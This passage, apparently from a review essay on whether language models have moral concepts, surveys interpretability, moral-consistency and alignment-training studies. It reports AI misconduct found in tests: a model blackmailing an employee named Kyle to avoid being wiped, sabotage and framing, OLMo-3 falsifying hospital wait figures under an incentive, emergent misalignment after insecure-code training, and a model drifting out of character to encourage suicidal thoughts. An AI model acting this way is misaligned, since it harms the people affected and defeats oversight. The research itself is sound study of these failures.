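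An earlier search on different pairs had found ten heads in each model that seemed especially moral. But a larger effect on moral phrases was weak evidence that a head was special. In one small model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral phrases than on neutral ones, because nearly every effect was larger on the moral phrases. The main experiment therefore measured the ten heads' share of the total effect on each pair. The table compares these shares for different kinds of pair. A ratio of 1 means the heads have the same share for both kinds, and the brackets give confidence intervals, at the 97.5% level in the first row.

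| Kinds of pair compared | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral ÷ other norms | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) |
| Moral ÷ things | 1.19 (1.11 to 1.26) | 1.09 (1.02 to 1.16) |
| Other norms ÷ things | 1.19 (1.13 to 1.26) | 1.21 (1.14 to 1.28) |
| Other norms ÷ events in people's lives | 1.11 (1.04 to 1.19) | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) |

The ten heads carried no larger share for moral pairs than for pairs about tents, parties, hedges and statistics. The researchers decided before running the models to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as too close to 1 to matter, and both intervals in the first row fall within that range.

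The heads did carry about a fifth more for the non-moral norms than for things. The last row, which uses 58 extra pairs about good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, suggests that judging someone's conduct explains only part of this difference. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share for these pairs as for the non-moral norms. The mechanism therefore seems to handle what is good or bad for people as well as what people do well or badly.

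The models depend on these heads. When Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' output with its average, the models typically lost 23% of their preference on moral pairs and 28% on the other norms. Without the word "morally", the losses were 18% and 21%. They also tried 400 scenarios from the published test ETHICS. In one acceptable scenario, someone trains an enormous dog to shake hands, and in an unacceptable one, someone smothers a crying baby. Disabling the heads removed 37 to 39% of the difference between the acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

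Steering gave a similar result. The researchers computed a direction from the non-moral norms alone, by subtracting the hidden states for the worse versions from those for the better ones. Adding it made all 14 models respond more approvingly to every kind of phrase, including the moral ones. A direction that separates inspecting a tent from forgetting it can therefore make a model describe mocking a child more favorably, whether or not its judgment changes.

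The sparse autoencoder features that had seemed to represent morality mostly detected the word "morally". They activated almost as strongly on the nonsensical "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a moral phrase, and barely activated on moral phrases without that word. Anyone who compared moral prompts ending in "morally" with neutral prompts ending in something else would have mistaken them for features of morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* avoids this mistake because its scenes about social conventions have the same format as its moral scenes.

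### What the moral label adds

The models could still distinguish moral matters from other kinds. Each prompt gave five examples, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of" for the models to complete. For 81 to 92% of the prompts, the models gave the highest probability to the standard that the human raters had chosen. Guessing among the five standards would match the raters 20% of the time.

In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues found a direction associated with words such as "morality" and "ethics". When the researchers removed this direction, or swapped in the direction for another standard, seven of these models favoured comforting a child over mocking one, and the better act in other moral pairs, 2 to 11% less strongly. The same changes had a smaller effect or none on the other pairs. So the information that a matter is moral has a small role in the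 moral verdict.

The study also illustrates the difference between information that researchers can read from a model and information that the model uses. A classifier could identify which of the five standards a phrase involved 83% of the time, whether it used the output of the ten important heads or of ten random heads. Yet the important heads accounted for much the same share of the effect for all five standards.

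The moral pairs also tend to differ in subject matter from the others, so the researchers wrote 23 sets of "twins" that share a subject. In one set, a driver sets off with a child's seatbelt unfastened in one case and their own unfastened in the other. The danger is the same, but the first driver is mainly wronging someone else and the second is mainly being foolish. A classifier trained on the original pairs picked out the moral twin in 90% of cases, so the models' hidden states encode more than the topic.

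The models' verdicts sometimes reflected the difference as well. The preference for the safer version was significantly stronger for the moral twin in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and never significantly weaker. But when Liga and colleagues disabled neurons that had helped distinguish moral pairs from the rest, the verdicts on both twins weakened by about the same amount. Those neurons seem to respond to the kind of harm described rather than to who suffers it.

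These experiments don't show how a large chatbot judges a case in conversation, because the models were fairly small and even those with posttraining received plain text without the usual chat format. The models also had to express their judgement in evaluative words. When they instead had to choose between the two versions, labelled A and B, disabling the ten heads typically removed about a quarter of their preference for the morally better option, but this effect was larger than that of every random set of ten heads in only 6 of the 14 models. In the other models, the heads may have more to do with finding a word of praise or blame than with choosing between acts.

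### Central and marginal cases

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, ask how a model arranges moral cases in relation to one another. They start from prototype theory, which holds that people organise a concept around its central cases. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and torture is a more typical act of cruelty than an unkind remark. If a model represented moral concepts this way, it would keep opposed categories apart and place typical cases nearer the centre of their category than marginal ones.

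Li and colleagues studied 23 models and found that many failed to separate opposed moral categories or to preserve the differences between typical and marginal cases within a category. Larger models had the same problems, as did models that had gone through further stages of alignment training.

This seems to conflict with the other studies, in which classifiers separated moral categories quite well. One explanation is that a classifier looks for any direction that separates two groups, even if they are mixed together in most other respects. Reblitz-Richardson observed something similar in the largest OLMo model. When software grouped the hidden states by overall similarity, without using the foundation labels, the groups showed almost no correspondence to the moral foundations.

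Li and colleagues then compared two kinds of training on the same 251,334 human moral annotations. Ordinary training on responses taught the models to give the intended judgements, but it left their internal categories largely unchanged and made the models more vulnerable to disguised harmful requests. The other kind adjusted the models' internal representations directly to match how people categorise moral cases, without training any responses. This improved the models' stated judgements less, but it consistently made models of different sizes more resistant to such requests.

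A model that has learned only the responses is a little like Dummett's badly taught pupil, who sorts arguments into valid and invalid but does nothing else with the distinction. The alternative training produced better results on requests that do not ask for a moral verdict, which suggests that how a model arranges moral cases can affect what it will do.

The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had altered a single direction in an otherwise unchanged model. Training on so many annotations changes many things at once, so the extra resistance could come from a side effect. A model could also have moral concepts without this structure. Someone who thought all lies were equally wrong would have no use for the idea of a typical wrongful lie, but she would still have the concept of wrongness.

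### Whether a general mechanism is enough

The models that Liga and colleagues tested seem to have a general mechanism for good and bad, together with information about which standard applies. A sceptic could say that these models have the concept "bad" and attach the label "moral" to some of its instances, but lack the concept of wrongness.

A concept does not need a mechanism of its own, though. A shopkeeper adds up prices with the same arithmetic she uses for distances, and she still has the concept of a price. Her total is a price because of its connection with the rest of what she does, such as asking the customer to pay it. If Sackris is right that people have no separate moral faculty, requiring a separate mechanism would mean that people lack moral concepts too.

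A similar test applies to the moral label. Forgetting a tent and mocking a child are both bad, but different things follow from them. A camper travelling alone who forgets his tent will have an uncomfortable night but owes nobody an apology. Someone who mocks a child owes the child an apology, bystanders may reproach him, and a teacher's permission would not have made the mockery acceptable. The label could control these conclusions without making the model's disapproval any stronger.

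The effect of 2 to 11% is therefore poor evidence that the moral category plays little role in these models. It measures how much the category adds to the strength of their approval or disapproval, and there is no reason to expect it to add much. People can think it very foolish to skip a safety check and only slightly wrong to tell a white lie. But the finding doesn't show that the category has the right consequences either. If all it did was help a model to say "morality" when asked what kind of case it was given, it would only sort cases, like a second pair of trays on the card-sorting machine.

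A defender of Wedgwood's theory might welcome a general mechanism, because his rule is about what is better to do, all things considered, and that includes prudence and manners as well as morality. But the mechanism also responds to harvests and raffles, which are not options anyone can choose. Wedgwood's rule also leads to an intention, whereas in most of these experiments the model only produces an adjective. The result most relevant to his theory is the choice between options A and B, where the evidence for the shared heads was weakest.

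Non-cognitivists need a state that tends to guide conduct as well as speech. The shared direction for approval is a natural candidate because it shifts a model's evaluation of nearly anything. But a verdict is only the most immediate part of a consequence role, and Liga and colleagues did not test whether the direction also changes the advice a model gives or the requests it carries out. The other steering experiments have a similar limit, since one measured questionnaire ratings and another measured continuations of short prompts.

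Researchers could use the same methods to test whether the moral label has the right role. Suppose someone who has kept a lost wallet asks a model what to say if he meets the owner. An experimenter could replace the model's direction for morality with its direction for prudence while it processes the question. If the label has the right role, the model should become less likely to recommend an apology and more likely to discuss the chance of getting caught, even if it still describes keeping the wallet as a bad idea. The experimenter could then ask it to write a false message to the owner. If the model had tended to refuse because the message would wrong someone, it should now be more likely to write it, provided that the lie looked safe.

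## Whether models act on their moral judgements

Most people who use a chatbot cannot inspect its hidden states, but they can compare what it says with what it does, as they already do with other people. If someone says that lateness is disrespectful but always arrives late, her friends stop taking the remark seriously.

There are good reasons to judge a model's moral talk in the same way. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human moral writing, so it can say that deceiving the wallet's owner is wrong even if that judgement affects nothing else it does. People increasingly let models act for them. Someone who has a model answer her emails needs to know whether it will deceive people on her behalf, and what it says about deception helps her only if it predicts this. On this view, saying "that would be wrong" gives listeners a reason to expect the speaker to act accordingly,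 so a speaker who never does has misled them, even if the verdict was true.

A model can give good moral advice even if it would not act on that advice, just as a doctor who smokes can give excellent advice about smoking. A user who only wants advice can examine the model's reasons and ignore what it would do. How the model would act matters most when it will be acting, or when the user cannot check its judgement any other way.

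### A test with an invented example

One way to measure these dispositions is to ask how much more often a model declines acts it judges wrong than similar acts it judges permissible:

score = share of acts judged wrong that it declines − share of matched acts judged permissible that it declines

Suppose an examiner writes pairs of requests for a message telling someone that nobody has found their lost wallet or phone. In one request of each pair, the sender is the finder, who has the item in his pocket. In the other, the sender is a clerk who has searched the lost property office and found nothing. The examiner asks a model whether it would be acting wrongly by writing each message. She keeps 100 pairs in which the model says that writing the finder's message would be wrong and writing the clerk's would be permissible. Then, in new conversations that do not mention right or wrong, she asks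 it to write the messages.

Suppose the model declines 80 of the 100 finders' requests and 15 of the 100 clerks' requests. Its score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. A model that declined everything it judged wrong and nothing it judged permissible would score 1. An overcautious model that declined 80 requests of each kind would score 0, although the finders' requests alone would suggest that it acted on its moral judgements. With samples of this size, chance could move the score by about 0.1 in either direction, so 0.65 is well above zero.

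The test uses the model's own verdicts, so a model with unusual moral views can still score well. The model is also asked about its own act of writing the message rather than the finder's act.

### What refusal training could hide

A score of 0.65 would show that the model's refusals correlate with its verdicts, but not that the verdicts cause the refusals. Posttraining might have taught it the two separately, so that both depend on the wallet in the sender's pocket but not on each other. Similarly, if a building's fire alarm and sprinklers each have their own smoke detector, they go off together, but disconnecting the alarm would not stop the sprinklers.

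There is some evidence that a model's refusals and moral judgements can be separate in this way. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes earlier experiments on an OLMo-3 model from Ai2, in which refusals depended on a single direction associated with harm, while moral judgements drew on a much broader set of moral representations.

To find out whether the verdict affects what the model does, the examiner has to change the verdict and leave the request as it was. She could train a copy of the model to judge the finders' messages permissible, without ever showing it a request to write one. She could also alter the model's internal representation of the act. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes interventions of this general kind in a simple grid world with no moral content, where researchers edit a model's written reasoning or its internal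 activity and see whether its next action changes.

In the invented example, suppose the altered model now classifies writing the finders' messages as permissible. If it declines only 20 of them instead of 80, the original verdict caused most of its refusals. If it still declines 80, the original score came from separate habits of judging and refusing. The studies of moral consistency described below do not change the verdict alone, so their results do not settle whether a model's verdicts affect its actions.

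### Principles, rankings and particular cases

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now long out of date, apply the principles they endorse. They used one questionnaire to ask how relevant considerations such as unfair treatment are to right and wrong, and another to ask how wrong 68 particular acts were, such as taking a shortcut to win a marathon. By the researchers' definition, a person who says that fairness matters enormously but sees nothing wrong with the shortcut is a hypocrite.

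In an earlier study of people, answers to the general questionnaire explained between 17 and 38% of the variation in judgements about particular acts. For the two models, the figure was usually below 8% and never much above 10%. A model's endorsement of a value rarely predicted how it judged violations of that value. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which answers go together within each questionnaire but lacked the "conceptual mastery" to connect the two questionnaires.

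Their method makes this conclusion doubtful. They treated each run of a model as a different person, but all 189 valid responses from GPT-4 came from the same model. People's values differ, so a study of people can find that those who care more about fairness also condemn cheating more. If GPT-4 had rated fairness as highly important and condemned cheating in every run, its answers would have been coherent, but the analysis would have found no relationship because nothing varied. The runs did differ systematically within each questionnaire, but those differences might only reflect how readily the model chose ratings at the top of the scale.

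*Virtue Semantics* (2025) used several methods to estimate how much importance Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4 models gave to different virtues. All the models were inconsistent to some degree. Even the most consistent model's ranking did not closely match its choices in simple dilemmas where virtues conflicted. But a ranking does not commit anyone to a particular choice in every conflict, since someone can value honesty above kindness and still tell a small lie to prevent great distress.

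In a larger study, *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared self-reported values with choices in 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation was 0.3 for ten frontier models and 0.4 for 55 human participants. If people's choices match their self-reported values almost as poorly as models' choices do, a poor match cannot show that models lack moral concepts.

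The ten models also made nearly identical choices, whereas pairs of people ranged from strong agreement to strong disagreement. This suggests that similar training shaped the models' choices. Models did up to 6.6% worse when told to hold a particular value, such as generosity, than when asked to identify the option that expressed it.

### Acting against a stated judgement

These studies mostly compare one kind of answer with another. Agents can send emails or change files, so researchers can observe more of their conduct. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing and doing "widens sharply" when models work as autonomous agents. In stress tests, models that did well on moral questions could act destructively when they had conflicting goals or were under social pressure.

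Reblitz-Richardson measured this gap with 248 short scenarios in which someone has a reason to break a moral norm. In one, Dana works in hospital administration. The average wait in the emergency room was 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. She can report the true figure, adjust some hand-filled records and report 29 minutes, or ask for an extension.

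In one conversation, the model says which option Dana should choose. In a separate conversation, it is told that it is Dana and must choose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when it acted as Dana, it reported a false figure of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Each scenario also has a version without the incentive. In that version of Dana's scenario, the model falsified the figure in no more than half of its attempts.

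In about a third of the main scenarios, the model's judgement was too unstable to compare with its actions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore focused on scenarios where the judgement was stable and the pressure had some effect. In 19% of these, most of the model's attempts went against its judgement, compared with 10% of their twins. These percentages don't estimate how often the model contradicts itself in general, because its actions determined which scenarios were included. The difference of about 10 percentage points was at the limit of what the experiment could detect.

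The probability that the model gives each option before it picks one is a more sensitive measure. With the incentive, OLMo-3 gave the norm-breaking option an average probability of 44% across these scenarios when acting and 26% when judging, a gap of 18 points. Without the incentive, the figures were 28% and 16%, a gap of 12 points. So the model gave more probability to breaking the norm when acting than when judging even when it had nothing to gain, and the incentive widened the gap by 5.4 points (calculated from unrounded figures).

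Indecision does not explain the incentive's effect. An indecisive model would sometimes seem to act against its judgement by chance, but the effect rose to 7.9 points when Reblitz-Richardson used only the scenarios where OLMo-3 gave the same answer to four differently worded questions.

The comparison was still slightly unfair, because the model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. Reblitz-Richardson then compared five models on 586 scenarios, allowing only a single letter for both the judgement and the action. The table shows how many percentage points the incentive added to the gap between acting and judging, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows the gap when the model was instructed to break the norm, as a check that the method could detect a large gap.

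| Model | Added by the incentive | Gap when ordered to break the norm |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.9) | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6) | 62 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.8 (−2.3 to 0.9) | 52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.8) | 50 |

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ai2's Tulu 3 started from the same pretrained model, but only Meta's version showed an effect, so the difference must come from posttraining. The effect was already absent after the first stage of Tulu 3's posttraining, but it is unclear from the experiment which part of that stage mattered.

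The effects in the table are small, and so are all five models. The three null results do not show that a verdict guides what those models do, because a model could give the same letter in both conversations by responding to the same features of the options each time. The scenarios also lack the matched permissible acts that the verdict-action score requires, since the act is still wrong without the incentive.

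### Thinking before acting

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether reasoning about a moral choice beforehand makes a model less likely to break a norm, using the two models that showed a gap. Before choosing, each model either reasoned about what was at stake or wrote a neutral restatement of the situation. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, moral reasoning lowered the probability of the norm-breaking option by 35 percentage points compared with the restatement. For OLMo-3, the reduction was 8 points, but the word limit cut off most of its reasoning. A single sentence naming the norm had about a third as much effect on OLMo-3 as the reasoning did.

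Reasoning also lowered the probability when there was no incentive, so it does more than counteract incentives. In nearly all of these scenarios, though, following the norm was also the less harmful option. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had Claude and GPT models write more scenarios, in which following the norm is the more harmful option, and kept 264 of them. In these, an agent can follow a written approval procedure and let someone who is absent suffer a loss, or openly break the procedure and prevent the loss. The agent can also contact the person who gives approval, which follows the procedure but happens too late to prevent the loss.

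GPT-OSS-20B chose to break the procedure and protect the third party in 54% of these scenarios without reasoning, and in 25% after reasoning. It switched directly between following the procedure and breaking it in 44 scenarios, and 42 of those switches were to following it. After reasoning, OLMo-3 also chose to follow the procedure more often, while Llama chose to contact the approver more often. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that deliberation is guided by the stated rule rather than by the harm.

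A model that used "wrong" to mean "against the rules", as Blair thought psychopaths did, might behave like this, but so might a conscientious official who thinks AI agents should never override an approval procedure. When Reblitz-Richardson asked GPT-OSS-20B for a separate moral judgement, it favoured the action the model had taken after reasoning in 25 of 31 clear cases. In those cases, reasoning seems to have brought the model's conduct into line with its considered view, even if that view is questionable. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of the scenarios and would have broken the procedure in nine.

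In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), models stated their values, reasoned, and then wrote dialogue for 4,941 everyday scenarios. The dialogue often failed to match the stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved the match more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. These results may differ from Reblitz-Richardson's because the tasks differ. A model that picks a letter can follow its reasoning in one step, but a model that writes a conversation makes many choices of wording, any of which may depart from the value it has just endorsed.

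Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An examiner who checks the written reasoning for a moral judgement before an action could then miss a judgement that affected the action, or find one that had no effect on it.

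### What training changes

If moral judgement and conduct depend on a shared concept, training one should often affect the other. Researchers at Anthropic tested a similar idea after finding that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that an employee called Kyle is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. A model that chose to threaten him wrote that this "could be considered blackmail" but called it an ethical grey area and stressed how much was at stake. This is a doubtful example of a model acting against its own moral judgement, because it never quite concluded that blackmail was wrong.

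*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Before this training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

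They then trained a model on transcripts in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The assistant never had to resist temptation itself, yet the model's misbehaviour in the tests fell almost to zero. It took 28 times as much training on near-copies of the tests to get the same result. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. This is good evidence that a model's moral talk and its conduct are connected, because if they were entirely separate, training it to advise people should not have changed how it acted as an agent.

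However, something other than the concept of wrongness may connect the advice to the model's conduct. The advice helped much less when the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The rate was then 19%, barely better than before any training. The rewritten answers may have improved the model's conduct by teaching it what sort of assistant to be. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Anthropic reports in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that teaching models the content of a document like the constitution also improves how they generalise from later alignment training.

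However, some of the findings suggest that part of what Claude 4 learned from its safety training was tied to the chat format. Anthropic used ordinary chat, without tools, for nearly all of that training, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap largely explains the blackmail. Adding tools to some of the training conversations improved the model's conduct in the tests, even though it never needed to use them. By contrast, an adult who thinks blackmail is wrong does not need separate training to avoid it when using email.

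Bad conduct can also spread from one task to others. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws and not tell users about them. As Fukui summarises their results, the models then showed harmful behaviour unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the models must have been responding to something about the situation, perhaps whether the assistant was deceiving the user or helping them.

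Lindsey judged in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

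### Which pattern a shared concept predicts

If one representation of wrongness guides a model's decisions in many kinds of task, training that strengthens or weakens its influence should change the model's behaviour widely. The effects of training on ethical advice and on insecure code fit this prediction, but the narrow effects Lindsey describes seem to count against it.

But narrow training may never involve the concept. A child can learn by repetition to say "thank you" to her grandmother without feeling grateful or learning to thank anyone else. If she then doesn't thank the bus driver, that doesn't show she has no concept of gratitude. Similarly, a model might learn to leave the bait alone in one kind of story without learning anything about wrongness. The rate of 15% after 10,000 good examples shows that this training barely changed the model's conduct, but it doesn't show whether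 the model had a moral concept that better training could have used.

An effect on conduct across many tasks does not require a specifically moral concept. Liga and colleagues found a general mechanism for good and bad, and changing it could have such an effect. Training could also have this effect by changing the model's character as a whole.

A more specific experiment could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose researchers use only examples of advice to teach a model that something it had considered harmless, such as looking through a colleague's calendar without asking, is wrong. If a shared concept connects the model's judgements to its conduct, it should stop doing this when it works as an agent. It should also avoid other acts that are wrong for the same reason, such as reading the colleague's notes, and otherwise behave as before. If the training had made its whole character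 more cautious, it would probably start declining unrelated requests too. An externalist would add that a new moral judgement can change the model's conduct only if the model already tends to avoid what it judges wrong.

### Ethical vocabulary and ethical processing

Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, proposes a distinction that is useful for all these tests. Fukui is a psychiatrist who has worked for 20 years with people who committed sexual violence. Some of them learn to talk perfectly about empathy for victims and plans to avoid reoffending, while their behaviour stays the same. Clinicians regard this as a warning sign. Fukui suggests that researchers who study models should likewise separate three things:

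- safety, which means not producing harmful output;
- compliance, which means reproducing the vocabulary and behaviour that ethical instructions ask for;
- ethical processing, which includes weighing alternatives, applying principles consistently and considering other people as individuals.

A model that declines a request because it detects a forbidden topic could be safe without any ethical processing. To study the difference between safe behaviour and ethical processing, Fukui ran over 600 simulations in which ten agents talked for 16 turns while a script put them under growing social pressure, including sexual pressure and threats of exclusion. The agents also had private monologues. GPT-4o mini repeated the vocabulary of its ethical instructions more closely than three other models in nearly every condition, but it scored lowest for deliberation. In English, its average deliberation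 score was 4, compared with 44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, repeating the vocabulary did not correlate significantly with any of the three measures of ethical processing.

The study's weakness is that these measures also depend largely on vocabulary. The deliberation score counts phrases such as "from her perspective" and "another option would be", so a model could raise its score by learning to use them. Longer answers also tend to contain more of them. Fukui presents the measures as exploratory. The distinction is still sound, but a good test of ethical processing would have to show that considering the other person's perspective changed what the model did next.

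### Weakness of will and hypocrisy

An offender who talks well about empathy and then reoffends may have been lying, or he may have meant what he said and given in later. Neither explanation implies that he lacks the concept of wrongness. Philosophers use the term "weakness of will" for acting against one's own judgement about what one should do. The adult on the train would show it if she kept a wallet to pay her rent while thinking she ought to return it. A hypocrite professes values he does not live by. According to the philosophers Roger Crisp and Christopher Cowton, whom Nunes and colleagues cite, different kinds of hypocrites all fail to take morality seriously.

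Nunes and colleagues call their two models hypocrites but also suggest that the models may not have mastered the concepts involved. These conclusions are in tension, because calling someone a hypocrite normally presupposes that he understands what he professes. A parrot that says "Stealing is wrong" and then takes a biscuit is not a hypocrite, because it doesn't understand what it said. Nunes and colleagues avoid a contradiction by defining hypocrisy as a conflict between professed values and particular judgements, and they acknowledge that "deception" is probably the wrong word for what models do.

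We usually distinguish a weak-willed person from someone who has only learned what to say by looking at when they fail to do what they say is right, and at what else they do. A weak-willed person gives in more often when the temptation is stronger and less often when she stops to think. Her judgement also has other effects, such as guilt, excuses or attempts to put things right. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct partly fit this description, because an incentive made them more likely to act against their judgements and reasoning made them less likely to.

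Reblitz-Richardson prefers a simpler explanation, that posttraining teaches models to pursue whatever goal the context gives them. When the model acts as Dana, the bonus gives it a goal it does not have when it judges her. But human weakness of will also involves a desire that competes with a judgement. The more important difference is that the adult who keeps the wallet thinks it is wrong while she is keeping it. The model gave its judgement in another conversation, and the experiment does not show that it thought falsifying the figure was wrong while it was doing so.

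Researchers could look for a representation of wrongness while the model is choosing, and test whether strengthening it makes the model less likely to give the false figure. If the representation is active but the incentive outweighs it, the comparison with weakness of will would fit. If it is absent, the model would be more like a busy clerk who changes a number without noticing that this is a lie. People often overlook moral questions in this way and still have moral concepts. But if a clerk noticed such questions only when asked about them, it would be hard to tell whether she understood "wrong" or had only learned how to answer.

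## Who or what would have the concept

A habit of returning lost wallets belongs to a person, but a language model's tendency to decline deceitful requests is harder to attribute, because the same model can write in the voice of people with opposite moral views.

Suppose a novelist asks a model to speak as Silas, a pickpocket, and to say whether someone who finds a wallet on a train may keep it. The model has Silas say there is nothing wrong with keeping it, since careless people deserve to lose their money. In another conversation, without that instruction, the same model says that keeping the wallet is wrong. One might attribute the concept of wrongness to the network, the trained character or the text.

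The network is the trained weights and the computation they carry out. It produced both answers, and with other instructions it could produce a bishop's or a Stoic's. The trained character is the assistant that users normally meet, and it gave the second answer. While the model was speaking as Silas, the character either was playing a part, as an actor does, or had given way to a different character. The text is just the words. Silas's speech means what it does because of how people use English, and it would mean the same if the novelist had typed it herself.

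A text can express the concept of wrongness but cannot possess it, because a text has no thoughts. A sign that reads "Stealing is wrong" draws no conclusions and has no tendency to return stolen goods. So if only the text a model produces has moral meaning, nothing in the model has moral concepts, however good its answers are.

The conflict between the two answers is not by itself a reason to deny that the network has the concept. Novelists write villains whose opinions they reject, and they could hardly do it well without moral concepts. But a novelist also has moral views of her own, which influence what she does, such as whether she returns a wallet she finds. The nearest thing a language model has to such views is its trained character, so whether the model has moral concepts in the way a novelist does depends a good deal on how stable that character is.

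### Verdicts that follow the prompt

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) studied how early models took on a moral outlook from their instructions. Psychologists have found that American liberals appeal mostly to care and fairness, while conservatives appeal more than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Simmons gave models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families 3,000 short scenarios and prompted them to explain, as a liberal or as a conservative, why an act was moral or immoral. The moral words in their explanations mostly followed the same pattern as in people. Only 11 of 60 comparisons went the other way, all by less than one point.

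The prompt dictated the verdict, so this experiment showed only that the models' reasons followed the political identity. Later work found that prompts can also change verdicts and conduct. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o blamed the narrator of a moral dilemma more when given any identity than when given none, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 blamed the narrator less. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a donation task in which models prompted to stress avoiding harm gave 39% less than models prompted to stress loyalty.

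Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas. The models rated 30 items from 0 to 5, ten times per persona. For each item, the researchers averaged a model's ratings for each persona, then calculated the standard deviation of those averages across personas. The mean of this standard deviation over all items ranged from about 0.7 to 1.0 points across models, so every model's answers changed with the persona, and by fairly similar amounts.

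The researchers also measured how much a rating varied when the same persona answered the same question again. The average standard deviation was about 0.3 points for the least consistent models and about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's consistency within a persona was almost unrelated to how much its ratings changed between personas, so its ratings can be very steady as Silas and equally steady but different as a bishop.

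Costa and colleagues conclude that a model's consistency depends mainly on posttraining, and that how far personas shift its answers depends mainly on pretraining. They infer this from how heavily consistency depends on which company made the model, but they did not compare models before and after posttraining.

None of these results shows that the trained character has no moral view, because the instructions asked for role-play, and an actor playing Silas should not give her own opinions. But the donation result suggests that a prompt can change a model's actions as well as its statements. If a disposition appears under one prompt and vanishes under another, the network has it only conditionally.

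### How firmly the character holds

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the trained character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as consultant, lawyer and ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. The researchers computed a direction they call the Assistant Axis from these averages.

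Moving a model's activity away from the assistant end of this axis made the model more likely to identify as someone else, while moving it toward that end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. The trained character therefore corresponds to a state of the network that affects what the model does, and is more than a convenient description.

However, Lu and colleagues conclude that posttraining "only loosely tethers" models to this state. Coding and practical questions kept the models in character, but conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the models' own workings often made them drift. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged thoughts of suicide. Keeping its activity within the normal range along the axis mitigated this. All three models are now several generations old, and the researchers did not test whether any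 had moral concepts.

When a model speaks as Silas, its usual character may be playing a part, or Silas may have replaced that character. When Lu and colleagues classified their models' answers, they separated those in which the model took on a role completely from those in which it still described itself as an AI. An examiner could look for a similar difference by interrupting Silas with a real request. Suppose the novelist mentions that she has found a wallet herself and wants help lying to its owner. If the model steps out of the story and objects, its usual character was only playing Silas and kept its disposition throughout. If the model helps as cheerfully as Silas would, Silas may have replaced its usual character.

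Attributing the concept to the character carries a risk, because defenders of this view could blame every lapse on some other character. People make a similar excuse when they say they were not themselves. The Assistant Axis suggests a way to check. Researchers could measure whether a model was in character before looking at what it did, and count only in-character lapses against it.

### Morality in the social record

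Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that the network has moral concepts even before posttraining gives it a character. They start from a general theory of meaning in which one experience can be a sign of another, as a loud noise is a sign of danger. The concept of a thing consists of everything it signifies and everything that signifies it. For example, a child gradually connects the word "unfair" with effort, reward and rules of behaviour, and when she complains that something is unfair, she invokes all of these.

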